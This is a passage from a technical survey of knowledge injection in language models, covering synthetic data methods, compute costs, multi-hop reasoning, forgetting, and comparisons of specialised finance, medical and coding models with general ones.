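SPA leads Active Reading on SQuAD and EntiGraph on QuALITY by about one point each. The tests have 974 and 4,609 questions respectively, so chance could account for either lead, and it is fairer to say that SPA matches the two methods than that it beats them. Matching them is still enough to make the case for SPA, because it is much simpler and its text for QuALITY came from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that costs about a fiftieth as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo.

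The quality of the model that writes the training text still matters. SPA scored 55.5% on QuALITY with 27 million tokens written by GPT-4o, but 52.3% with the same amount written by gpt-oss-120b. Reaching 57.0% with gpt-oss-120b took up to 17 times as much text.

SEAL was ahead when there was little synthetic text, then levelled off while the other methods kept improving. Tang and colleagues found that its passages had become very alike. In one of their tests, an ordinary compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more, reduced SEAL's output about 19-fold, compared with about 4-fold for SPA and Active Reading. SEAL's reward explains this fairly well. It was based on only five passages per document, and with so few, the best policy is to find one effective style and stick to it. But the thousandth passage in that style teaches the model almost nothing. A reward based on thousands of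 passages might preserve variety, but each measurement would require a much longer training run.

### Choosing which facts to repeat

SPA and EntiGraph start from a few hundred preselected documents. A developer who wants a model to know more about everything in Wikipedia also has to decide how to divide the synthetic text among subjects. In *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that most methods ignore this decision and generate text until they reach a token target, so some facts are repeated far more than others.

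Their method, KDoS, begins with about 14 million question-and-answer pairs drawn from Wikipedia. A language model lists the facts needed to answer each question, and a second program converts each list into a point in a space where similar subjects lie close together. KDoS combines neighbouring questions into new ones, and two models filter out those that are vague or wrong. To control the spread, it calculates a density,

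density = tokens ÷ volume of a ball whose radius is the average distance from the centre

KDoS prioritises new questions far from the centre when the collection is too dense, and those near it when the collection is too sparse. The final collection had 71 million questions and 9.3 billion tokens.

Li and colleagues then trained models on collections with the same number of tokens but different densities. A middle range of densities, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴, gave the best results for models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 10³⁶, the loss on test answers was up to 24.6% higher. These large differences in density reflect much smaller differences in distance, because volume changes enormously with radius in a space with many dimensions. In 100 dimensions, halving the average distance would multiply the density by about 10³⁰. The best range also depends on the program that places the questions in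 the space, so another team could not simply aim for the same numbers.

On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B scored 11.9% before training, 18.0% after training on text with no control over its distribution, and 21.6% with KDoS. KDoS beat the other ways of choosing text on five of the six tests. On the sixth, it narrowly lost to a simpler method that favours text the model finds hard to predict. That method was also close behind KDoS on most of the other tests, so it gives much of the benefit of controlling the distribution.

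The absolute scores were still low. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, KDoS raised accuracy from 3.5% to 8.0%. SPA reached 91.3% on SQuAD, probably mainly because its training data repeated the material many more times. Tang and colleagues used 120 million tokens for 200 paragraphs, or 600,000 tokens per paragraph, while KDoS had about 660 tokens for each of its 14 million starting questions. The SQuAD questions were also about the paragraphs used in training, whereas a SimpleQA question may concern something the synthetic text never covered.

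### What it costs

The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives the cost of Yang and colleagues' training. One pass through the synthetic text takes

6 × 8 billion × 455 million ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

They made two passes, which doubles this to 4.4 × 10¹⁹, and about a tenth of the training batches were general web text, which brings the total to roughly 4.9 × 10¹⁹. The run took about 41 hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Pretraining Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took

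6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

or about 15,000 times as much. A company that already has a pretrained model can therefore add a small library for almost nothing by comparison.

Writing the text takes additional computation. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 Turbo, so outsiders can't count its operations. But gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, and producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Writing 455 million tokens with it would therefore take about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a tenth of the computation used to train on them. Reading the source article for every passage can easily take more computation than writing does, unless the software saves its work between passages. Even so, the total is tiny compared with pretraining, not counting the pretraining of the model that writes the text.

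But injection can take far more compute per token of source text than ordinary pretraining does. Yang and colleagues expanded each token 350 times and trained on the result twice, a 700-fold increase. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 6.3 billion tokens, so treating all of it the same way would mean training on about 4.4 trillion tokens, nearly 30% of Llama 3's entire pretraining. Injection takes little compute overall because the libraries are small, and it would lose that advantage well before it covered the knowledge in a general model.

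At current rates, building a model's general knowledge by injection would take a training run as large as pretraining. Pretraining isn't necessarily more efficient, since it also repeats popular facts many times, and a better injection method might need fewer than 350 rewritings.

### Weights, retrieval or long inputs

In 2023, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* found that retrieval did better than further training, and that training on paraphrases brought no consistent improvement. But it used only about ten paraphrases per passage, far fewer than later experiments. In Tang and colleagues' tests, even plain paraphrasing reached 86.9% on SQuAD when it produced 4,000 times as much text as the original.

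With that much text, a trained model can answer from memory about as well as a model given the source. Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.4% on SQuAD when given the right paragraph, and 91.3% from memory after SPA training. Tang and colleagues also report that Active Reading's developers trained 8-billion-parameter models that did better from memory on part of SimpleQA than models given the full source text. Both results concern short factual questions about Wikipedia, which the models had very likely already seen in pretraining. On QuALITY's long articles, Llama 3 did worse with training than with retrieval, and did best with both.

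Developers can also put the whole library into the model's input with every question, since some recent models accept a million tokens or more. For an 8-billion-parameter model, reading 1.3 million tokens takes at least 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. At that rate, answering roughly 2,300 questions would take as much computation as Yang and colleagues' training run. A developer can process the library once and save the result, so it would take more questions to reach that total. But the saved data takes up a lot of memory, and the model still has to search through it for every answer.

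Retrieval is much harder to beat on computation. Eight extracts from the articles come to perhaps 2,000 tokens, which the model can read in about 3 × 10¹³ operations. The training run would have to replace about 1.5 million such readings before it saved anything. Retrieval also lets the hospital correct a dosing rule by editing one page, and it can show a doctor which page an answer came from. Training the rule into the weights offers neither advantage, and the model may keep using the old rule after the manual has changed.

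The better argument for training is that retrieval can miss relevant facts that the request doesn't point to. Someone who asks for a treatment plan may not name the patient's blood thinner, and a search based on the request could miss the warning about it. A model that has learned the manual's contents might raise the problem unprompted, much as the trained Llama 3 brought up cosmetic dentistry. Retrieval is the sensible default for exact facts that change often, while training makes more sense for stable background knowledge that bears on many different questions. Few published tests measure this second use, because nearly all of them use questions about a particular document.

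### Turning a document into a small add-on

Some newer methods aim to put knowledge into a model's weights without a separate training run for each library. They build on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters. A single weight matrix in an 8-billion-parameter model may be 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps this matrix fixed and trains two smaller ones, of 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, whose product it adds to the original. Together they have only 65,536 numbers, so a developer can store many such add-ons and swap them as needed.

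Producing a LoRA add-on usually takes training. Generative Adapter (Chen and colleagues, 2024) and Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (2026) instead use a second network that takes in a document and outputs the add-on directly, in seconds or less. Both methods train this network beforehand on many documents, so that the main model, with the add-on in place, answers as if the document were in its input. Most of the computation therefore happens before anyone knows which documents the system will need to learn.

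Capacity should not be a problem for one document. An add-on of this size in each of 32 layers has about 2.1 million numbers in total, which could hold 4 million bits if Allen-Zhu and Li's figure carries over. A 5,000-token article contains at most 85,000 bits. It is less certain that the second network can write add-ons for material unlike its training data, and a hospital would want to use it on documents that nobody has seen before.

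## Can a model reason with injected knowledge, and what does it lose?

Suppose a developer trains a model on the invented fact that Ilse Varga is the mayor of Lisbon. The easiest test is to have the model complete the training sentence, "Ilse Varga is the mayor of". A reworded question, such as "Which city does Ilse Varga run?", is harder. A question like "Which river flows through the city that Ilse Varga runs?" is harder still, because the training text never mentions the Tagus, so the model has to combine the new fact with one it learned earlier.

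High scores for knowledge injection mostly come from reworded questions about the injected facts. But people who inject knowledge usually also want the model to combine those facts with other information. For example, a hospital may want its model to connect a dosing rule to a patient's other medicines.

### From direct questions to broader ones

*Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (Jan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 126 facts about seven events of 2024, such as the Olympic Games and the fall of the Assad regime. The researchers turned each fact into four kinds of training example: a question with its answer, a sentence with a blank to fill, a French sentence to translate into English, and a sentence to convert into JSON, a structured data format. They fine-tuned five models, mostly small ones, on each kind separately.

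The direct test questions reworded the training questions so that they shared only essential names. For the broader questions, the team paid people to write ones that nobody could answer without the fact but that did not simply ask for it. These are the averages across the five models:

| Training task | Direct questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 53% | 24% |
| Filling blanks | 34% | 15% |
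| Conversion to JSON | 20% | 16% |
| Translation | 16% | 12% |

The paper's text gives 48% and 32% for the top two direct scores, but the averages from its table are higher. Before training, most models scored between 5% and 10%.

When a model translates a sentence or converts it to JSON, the fact is already in its input, so it can do well without storing anything. To answer a question or fill in a blank, it has to produce the fact from its weights. This is a simpler explanation for the differences between tasks than the one Jan and colleagues give, "the depth of cognitive engagement".

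Larger models did better on direct questions. After question-and-answer training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 38% of them correctly and the 72-billion-parameter version 72%, but even the largest model did much worse on broader questions. Some of that gap may have little to do with injection, since broader questions are harder even for someone who has the fact in front of them. Experiments that also put the fact in the model's input can separate this difficulty from the effect of injection.

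### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can fail to answer a question that needs only one injected fact if the question reverses the order in which the fact was taught. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented people, with 30 rewordings of each. After learning facts such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

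Next-token training explains this fairly well. Training on the Varga sentence makes "Lisbon" more probable after "Ilse Varga is the mayor of", but it doesn't make "Ilse Varga" more probable after "The mayor of Lisbon is".

A newer model had the same problem. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning gave close to zero accuracy on reversed facts, while putting the whole dataset in the model's input gave almost perfect accuracy. The model could therefore reverse facts it was given in its input, but rarely those it had learned through fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did better when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge about invented kinds of animals and objects, perhaps because related facts gave it other ways to reach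 the answer.

Changing the training data helps. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in its original and reversed order, keeping names intact in the reversed copy. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a different data recipe to raise a 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the dataset and write down what followed from it, then added those inferences to the training data. This matched or beat putting the facts in the input on many of their tests.

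Like EntiGraph's passages, this approach works by stating the consequences outright, which takes much more work as the library grows. Ten thousand facts form about 50 million pairs. Most pairs have no interesting consequences, but a developer can't always tell in advance which ones a user will need.

### Editing one fact and missing the consequences

Fact editing changes a single fact in the weights, usually by overwriting an old one. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits, to test what else changes. If a model learns that Lionel Messi has joined a team in another country, its answers about his league and country of residence should change, but not its answer about his mother. Three popular editing methods did poorly on most of these tests. Stating the new fact in the input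 did better than any of them.

One reason is that a transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. For the river question, it must identify Lisbon early enough for later layers to look up the river. *ROME*, a well-known editing method, writes each fact into one layer. If the model identifies Lisbon too late, it has already passed the layers that hold the next fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing the fact into several layers improved accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, or 96%, so accuracy rose only from about 16% to 32%.

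*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives a more detailed explanation. Its three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, recalled their newly trained facts 97–100% of the time and already knew most of the second facts. Without writing out any steps, they could combine two facts from pretraining about half the time, but only 30% of the time when the first fact was new. For example, fine-tuning on the fact that Ilse Varga runs Lisbon made "Lisbon" a likely word to output, but in the middle layers it did not bring the phrase "the city that Ilse Varga runs" any closer to the model's representation of Lisbon. Copying that representation into the right position alone roughly doubled the accuracy of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model.

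Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

penalty = ‖*h* − *e*‖² ÷ ‖*e*‖²

Here *h* is the list of numbers that represents the phrase at a chosen layer, and *e* is the list that the original model produces at that layer when it reads "This is about Lisbon". The penalty is zero when the two match. A second penalty keeps the representations of other people's cities from changing. With LEGIBLE, the three models correctly answered 62–71% of the two-step questions, more than they did when the questions used facts learned in pretraining.

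This is good evidence that fine-tuning, rather than the model's reasoning, causes much of the failure. The method is a less complete solution for injecting a whole library. In the main tests, Shi trained a separate add-on for each edit. The method also requires facts in a simple form, such as a person, a relation and a place, and a model that already knows about Lisbon.

### Combining two new facts

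Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested the harder case in which both facts are new. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training also included worked two-step questions about 450 such sets of facts, and the test covered another 243. The models learned the individual facts and did well at naming the city where a person's spouse was born when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

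Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of questions correctly when they combined one new fact with one from pretraining. It also did better than chance when both facts were new but appeared in the same training document.

An experiment with small transformers suggests why separate facts are so hard to combine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts and some two-step questions. However long it was trained, the model could answer a new question only if the second fact had already served as the second step of a training question. A model can learn an isolated fact by finding the answer in its lower layers and using the upper layers only to output it, so the upper layers are not trained to look that fact up. Running the text through the same layers twice largely solved the problem, because the second pass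 could use facts from the lower layers.

Looping may not be enough for a language model, though. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models to predict every token, as pretraining does, rather than only the answer. Both a standard and a looped transformer then failed almost completely when the entity linking the facts had not appeared in any two-step example. Their own design succeeded at first, but its accuracy fell as training continued.

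### What newer models can do

Large models have become much better at combining facts from pretraining without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Gemini's scores were helped by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gives the model more computation before it answers. Greenblatt also could not switch Gemini's reasoning off completely, so some hidden reasoning may have raised its scores. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

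Models still reason better with facts in their input than with facts stored in their weights. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested large open models, including versions of DeepSeek and Kimi, with reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the necessary facts among 16 sets of distractors, the models answered every two-step question correctly. When they had to rely on memory, they answered 37–64% correctly, although the researchers had checked that they knew each fact. On four-step questions, accuracy from memory was 12% or less.

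Written reasoning avoids much of this problem. Once a model has written "Ilse Varga runs Lisbon", "Lisbon" is in its input and naming the river is an ordinary one-step question. Strong models now usually reason in writing, so their failures when answering immediately matter less than they once would have. But written steps only help if the model recalls the right fact. A request for a treatment plan, for example, doesn't indicate that a warning about blood thinners is relevant.

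### Why training causes forgetting

Training on new facts can also damage old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because many facts and skills share the same weights. Take a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that computes

output = *a* × first input + *b* × second input

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by weights *a* and *b* and adds the results. Both weights start at 0.5, so inputs of 1 and 1 correctly give 1. The model must now learn that inputs of 1 and 0 also give 1. Training on the new example alone raises *a* to 1 and leaves *b* unchanged, because the second input is zero. The new answer is right, but inputs of 1 and 1 now give 1.5. Training on both examples together would find weights that fit both, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The model had room for both facts, but it lost the old one because it was trained only on the new one.

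Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) measured both learning and forgetting in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 117 news articles published after its pretraining ended. To measure learning, they asked it 468 questions about the articles, and to measure forgetting, they checked its average score on seven older tests of reasoning and common sense. Training on the original articles helped only modestly. Adding up to 40 rewritten versions of each article, in several styles, brought accuracy close to that of retrieving the right article. Llama-2 could write useful versions without help from a stronger model.

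A small amount of training raised the average on the older tests, possibly because next-token training suited the way those tests score answers. The average tended to fall as the number of rewritten versions grew. Retrieval lowered it more than most of the training methods did, but only because the researchers put news articles in front of every question, including questions unrelated to the news. A hospital could avoid most of that drop by searching its manual only for questions that need it.

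General tests can miss more specific damage. In Shi's experiments, after ordinary fine-tuning on an edit, Qwen2.5 kept 83% of its correct answers about unrelated facts but only 42% of those about the same relation for other people. In the Varga example, the model might start placing other mayors in Lisbon.

Repeated edits can do much more harm. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in sequence with five combinations of model and method. Three of the combinations fell to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, even though the edits still looked completely successful. A cautious version of LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged. But after the edits, the strength of the model's preference for its remembered answer over one in a retrieved passage varied 36% less from fact to fact, so the model was worse at telling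 reliable passages from unreliable ones.

### Unfamiliar facts and made-up answers

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know may also teach it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues sorted quiz questions by whether the model already knew the answers, then varied the share of unfamiliar ones in the training data. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm. One plausible reason for the mistakes is that training on unfamiliar answers rewards the model for answering confidently without the knowledge to do so.

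Later results partly qualify this. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught new facts through stories and multi-step questions, in five successive batches, without lowering MMLU scores. Abonizio and colleagues' brief training also did no general harm. But a multiple-choice exam always includes the right answer among its options, so neither result shows that a model will decline to answer when it should. Shi's finding about related facts suggests that the risk remains, at least with simple fine-tuning.

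### Limiting the damage

The usual first remedy is to mix old or general text into the new training data, as Yang and colleagues did with EntiGraph. In the two-weight example, this means training on both examples. Mixing takes extra computation and protects only the kinds of knowledge that the mixture covers.

Small add-on weights such as LoRA restrict how far training can change the model. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Dan Biderman and colleagues, describes the trade-off. But Shi's fine-tuned models still lost most of their answers about related facts, even though they used LoRA.

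Sparse updates change only the weights most relevant to the new material. Jessy Lin and colleagues tried this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), using a model with a large bank of memory slots. They updated only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on Natural Questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for ordinary fine-tuning, although it learned about the same amount with each method. However, the method requires a model that already has such a memory.

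### Knowledge as a substitute for general ability

Better methods may remove much of the forgetting, and LEGIBLE shows that injected facts need not be less usable than pretrained ones. But a model would still need the ability to reason with its facts, however many it stored. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) describes a test of this ability that doesn't depend on stored facts. Each prompt gave a pretrained model three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question that required combining two of these sentences. Guessing would score 33%. Only the largest transformers tested, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of general pretraining, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

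These models already had all the facts they needed, so injecting more would not have helped. Targeted training on two-step questions might help, but Zhang and colleagues' small model learned to combine facts only when the second step resembled its training. This counts against the strong claim, at least where the injected material consists of facts. How much a language model can do with a new fact seems to depend on how much broad training it has already had, which is largely the reverse of Lenat's expectation that a large stock of knowledge would make a program better at reasoning and learning.

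## Do models specialised in one field beat general ones?

Companies and universities have often reported that their specialised models for finance, medicine and programming beat general ones. But if what a model can do with a fact depends on how broadly it has trained, a specialised model should struggle against large general ones. How much the reported results mean depends on how the models were compared.

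Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own manuals, and the model scores five points higher than a general one on a medical test. The manuals may have helped, but the hospital may also have started from a better base model, spent more time on its prompts, or compared its model with one that was a year old. Its training data may also have included the test questions. A fair comparison needs the same base model, the same effort on prompts, models from the same date, and a test that neither model saw in training.

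Even then, a specialised model can improve on its own base and still lose to the best general model available. The improvement would support the weak claim, but the hospital would have been better off buying the general model.

### Finance

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described a 50-billion-parameter model that it had trained from random parameters. According to *BloombergGPT* (2023), the training collection held 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text, so the model was only about half specialised. One full pass through the collection would take

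6 × 50 billion × 708 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10²³ operations,

a little under a third of the pretraining compute of Llama 3 8B. *FinGPT* (2023) put the bill at about $2.67 million.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the tasks Bloomberg had used and copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper. The last row below gives accuracy, and the others give F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrong labels.

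| Task | BloombergGPT | Best of three older general models | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news and posts | 75.1 | 53.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 61.0 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering questions about company accounts | 43.4 | 36.3 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

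BloombergGPT never led GPT-4 except at finding names. It trailed by the most on questions about company accounts, which require several steps of arithmetic.

This comparison is fair on date and roughly fair on prompts, since Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 as many worked examples as Bloomberg had used. But GPT-4 differed from BloombergGPT in its data, its later training and probably its size, so we can't tell from the result whether the financial text helped. The older general models are a somewhat better guide. One of them, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters, and BloombergGPT still beat it on all four tasks. Financial text probably helped a model of BloombergGPT's size and period, though much less than whatever OpenAI did helped GPT-4.

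Of the small models in the last column, the best at finding names was a conditional random field, an older statistical method that needs no pretraining. It scored 82.7 after training on agreements similar to the test documents, and 17.2 after training on general text. Targeted training alone can produce the best results on a narrow labelling job, as long as the job stays the same.

### Medicine

A few years before 2023, pretraining on biomedical text gave small language models a clear advantage. By 2023 the leading medical system was Med-PaLM 2, which Google made by fine-tuning its large general model PaLM 2. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a plain prompt containing five examples.

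Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score on MedQA to 90.2% without changing its weights. For each new question, their method, Medprompt, finds the five most similar training questions that GPT-4 had already answered correctly and puts them in the prompt with the reasoning GPT-4 wrote for them. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer is used. GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples contained its own reasoning, compared with 83.8% when they contained reasoning that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2.

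Better prompts therefore raised GPT-4's score by nearly nine points, more than the original gap between the two systems. Med-PaLM 2 had also been tested with elaborate prompting, which made up to 44 calls to the model per question. But Medprompt depends on medical exam questions with answers, so GPT-4 was also using specialised data, in its input instead of its weights. Nori's group, most of whom worked at Microsoft, also could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen test questions in pretraining, although an earlier check had found no sign of it.

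A cleaner test compares each medical model with the model it came from. Jeong, Garg and colleagues did this in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) for seven public medical language models, most of which had gone through continued pretraining on biomedical articles. For each model and each test, they tried 11 prompt formats with 10 sets of worked examples and used separate questions to choose the best of the 110 combinations. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win only when the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models' scores excluded zero.

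With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons with their base models, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Of the seven medical models, only BioMistral-7B consistently beat its base model, and both were weak. Jeong's team also found that using one fixed prompt for every model, without a significance test, made medical training look better than it was.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended study of ten models, added questions about real clinical notes. These may be a better test than exam questions, since hospitals mostly work with patient records. The medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons on clinical notes and lost 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both the medical and the general model in each pair on a test's own training questions, the medical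 versions led by an average of 1.6% on medical knowledge but showed no significant advantage on clinical notes.

This is the fairest evidence in the field, and it counts against medical continued pretraining as developers practised it in 2023 and 2024. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, because leaks in the medical training data would have favoured the medical models, which lost. The base models had probably been trained on much of the same medical literature already, and the extra training may have caused some forgetting. Several of the medical models were also trained on articles largely as published, without the many rewritten versions that make injected facts usable, so the studies don't rule out better results from a better method.

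### A curriculum from a medical graph

A group at Princeton has made the strongest case for a better method. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as "mitotane may treat adrenal cancer". The Unified Medical Language System, or UMLS, is a large collection of medical vocabularies maintained by experts, and researchers had already turned parts of it into a graph of diseases and drugs. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, converted paths through that graph into exam questions:

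1. The program picks a starting concept with probability proportional to 1/(*f* + 1), where *f* is how often it has already used the concept. A concept used nine times is a tenth as likely to come up as an unused one, so the questions spread across the graph.
2. It follows one, two or three random links without returning to a concept. One path runs from adrenal cancer to mitotane, and from mitotane to high cholesterol, a side effect.
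3. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turns the path into a patient's case with four possible answers. For this path, a woman's cancer is stable after six months of standard treatment, but her cholesterol has risen. The case doesn't name mitotane, so the model has to supply the middle of the path itself.
4. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro sees the path and writes out the reasoning that leads to the answer.
5. Two models check the result, and the program keeps it only if both approve.

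Dedhia and colleagues produced 24,000 questions this way and used them to fine-tune QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Training took about 20 hours on eight H100 chips. On the cholesterol question, which comes from their test set, the original QwQ generated 3,672 tokens of reasoning and answered wrongly, while the fine-tuned model, QwQ-Med-3, generated 929 and gave the correct answer, the drug's side effect.

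The test set, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions made by the same procedure from paths of two to five links. QwQ-Med-3 beat other open models by 10 to 20%, as well as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One well-controlled comparison in the study used the same number of questions and the same compute for both kinds of training. Training on three-link paths worked better than training on single links, so practice at combining facts helped beyond learning the facts themselves.

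The comparison with o3 and Gemini was much less fair. QwQ-Med-3 answered each question up to 16 times and took a majority vote, while o3 and Gemini answered once. The researchers removed training questions whose whole path appeared in the test but deliberately kept ones that shared individual links, so their model had studied many of the facts in the test, in the same format. The gains over QwQ were largest on the hardest questions, but the researchers had defined these as the ones QwQ usually got wrong, and almost any other model would gain most on those.

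Outside exams show how much of the improvement carried over. These are scores for a single answer, without voting:

| Test | QwQ-32B | QwQ-Med-3 | OpenAI's o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.6% | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 69.3% | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 71.0% | 76.0% | not reported |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 90.5% | 90.6% | 94.0% |

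The specialised model did worse on the best-known exam and better on two others. When both models used majority voting, its five-point lead on PubMedQA shrank to 0.2 points. A small general model from OpenAI was well ahead on every test for which the study reports its score. The training seems to have made QwQ very good at questions from this graph without much changing its general medical ability.

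A follow-up added reinforcement learning. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 19,660 graph questions and then let it practise on another 5,000. A right answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 1. The model also earned

1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if it named at least two items on the path,

where coverage is the share of the path's terms that appear in its reasoning. This scored 83.6% on ICD-Bench, compared with 76.0% for fine-tuning alone on all the questions. The base model, the data and the test were the same, so the gain from reinforcement learning looks real. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage did worse than fine-tuning.

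Leaving aside a penalty for repetition, the reward is higher for a wrong answer that mentions the whole path (1.5 − 1 = 0.5) than for a right answer that mentions none of it (0.1). The model is therefore learning which concepts this graph connects at least as much as how to diagnose patients.

Kansal and Jha also report that their model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and that it scored highest on five-link questions, at 89.3%. They take this as a sign that it had learned to combine facts, since it had trained only on paths of up to three links. But Dedhia and colleagues had found no meaningful relation between path length and how difficult a question was for QwQ, so a good score on long paths may be weak evidence of this. The main results all come from ICD-Bench, and given the outside exams of 2025, that isn't enough to show that a 14-billion-parameter model is better at medicine than GPT-5.2.

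The general models also had to answer without the graph, although a hospital could let them look things up in it. In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues (2026) tried both training and lookup with a UMLS graph of 3.4 million concepts. They turned the graph into about 100 million tokens of text and continued the pretraining of two small, older models. BERT, a general model, improved, especially at answering questions. BioBERT, already trained on biomedical text, gave mixed results. They also let Llama 3 8B consult the graph, which raised its accuracy by more than 3 points on PubMedQA and 5 on another test, with no training. They used different models for training and retrieval, so the study can't rank the two methods. But BioBERT's smaller benefit fits what Jeong's group found. A model gains less from further training in a field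 when it has already learned more about that field.

### Coding

The best-documented commercial specialist of 2026 is Composer 2, a programming model that the code editor company Cursor released in March. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters (32 billion active). Cursor continued the model's pretraining on mostly code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside a copy of its editor. After reports about Composer 2's origin, Moonshot publicly confirmed that it was built on Kimi K2.5 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

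VentureBeat reported in the headline of *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* that the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May, according to *Model Drop*, and compared it with newer general models. The figures below are from Cursor's *Composer* page. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing in several programming languages, and CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers.

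| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2% | 63.2% | 61.6–64.8% | 59.2–64.3% |

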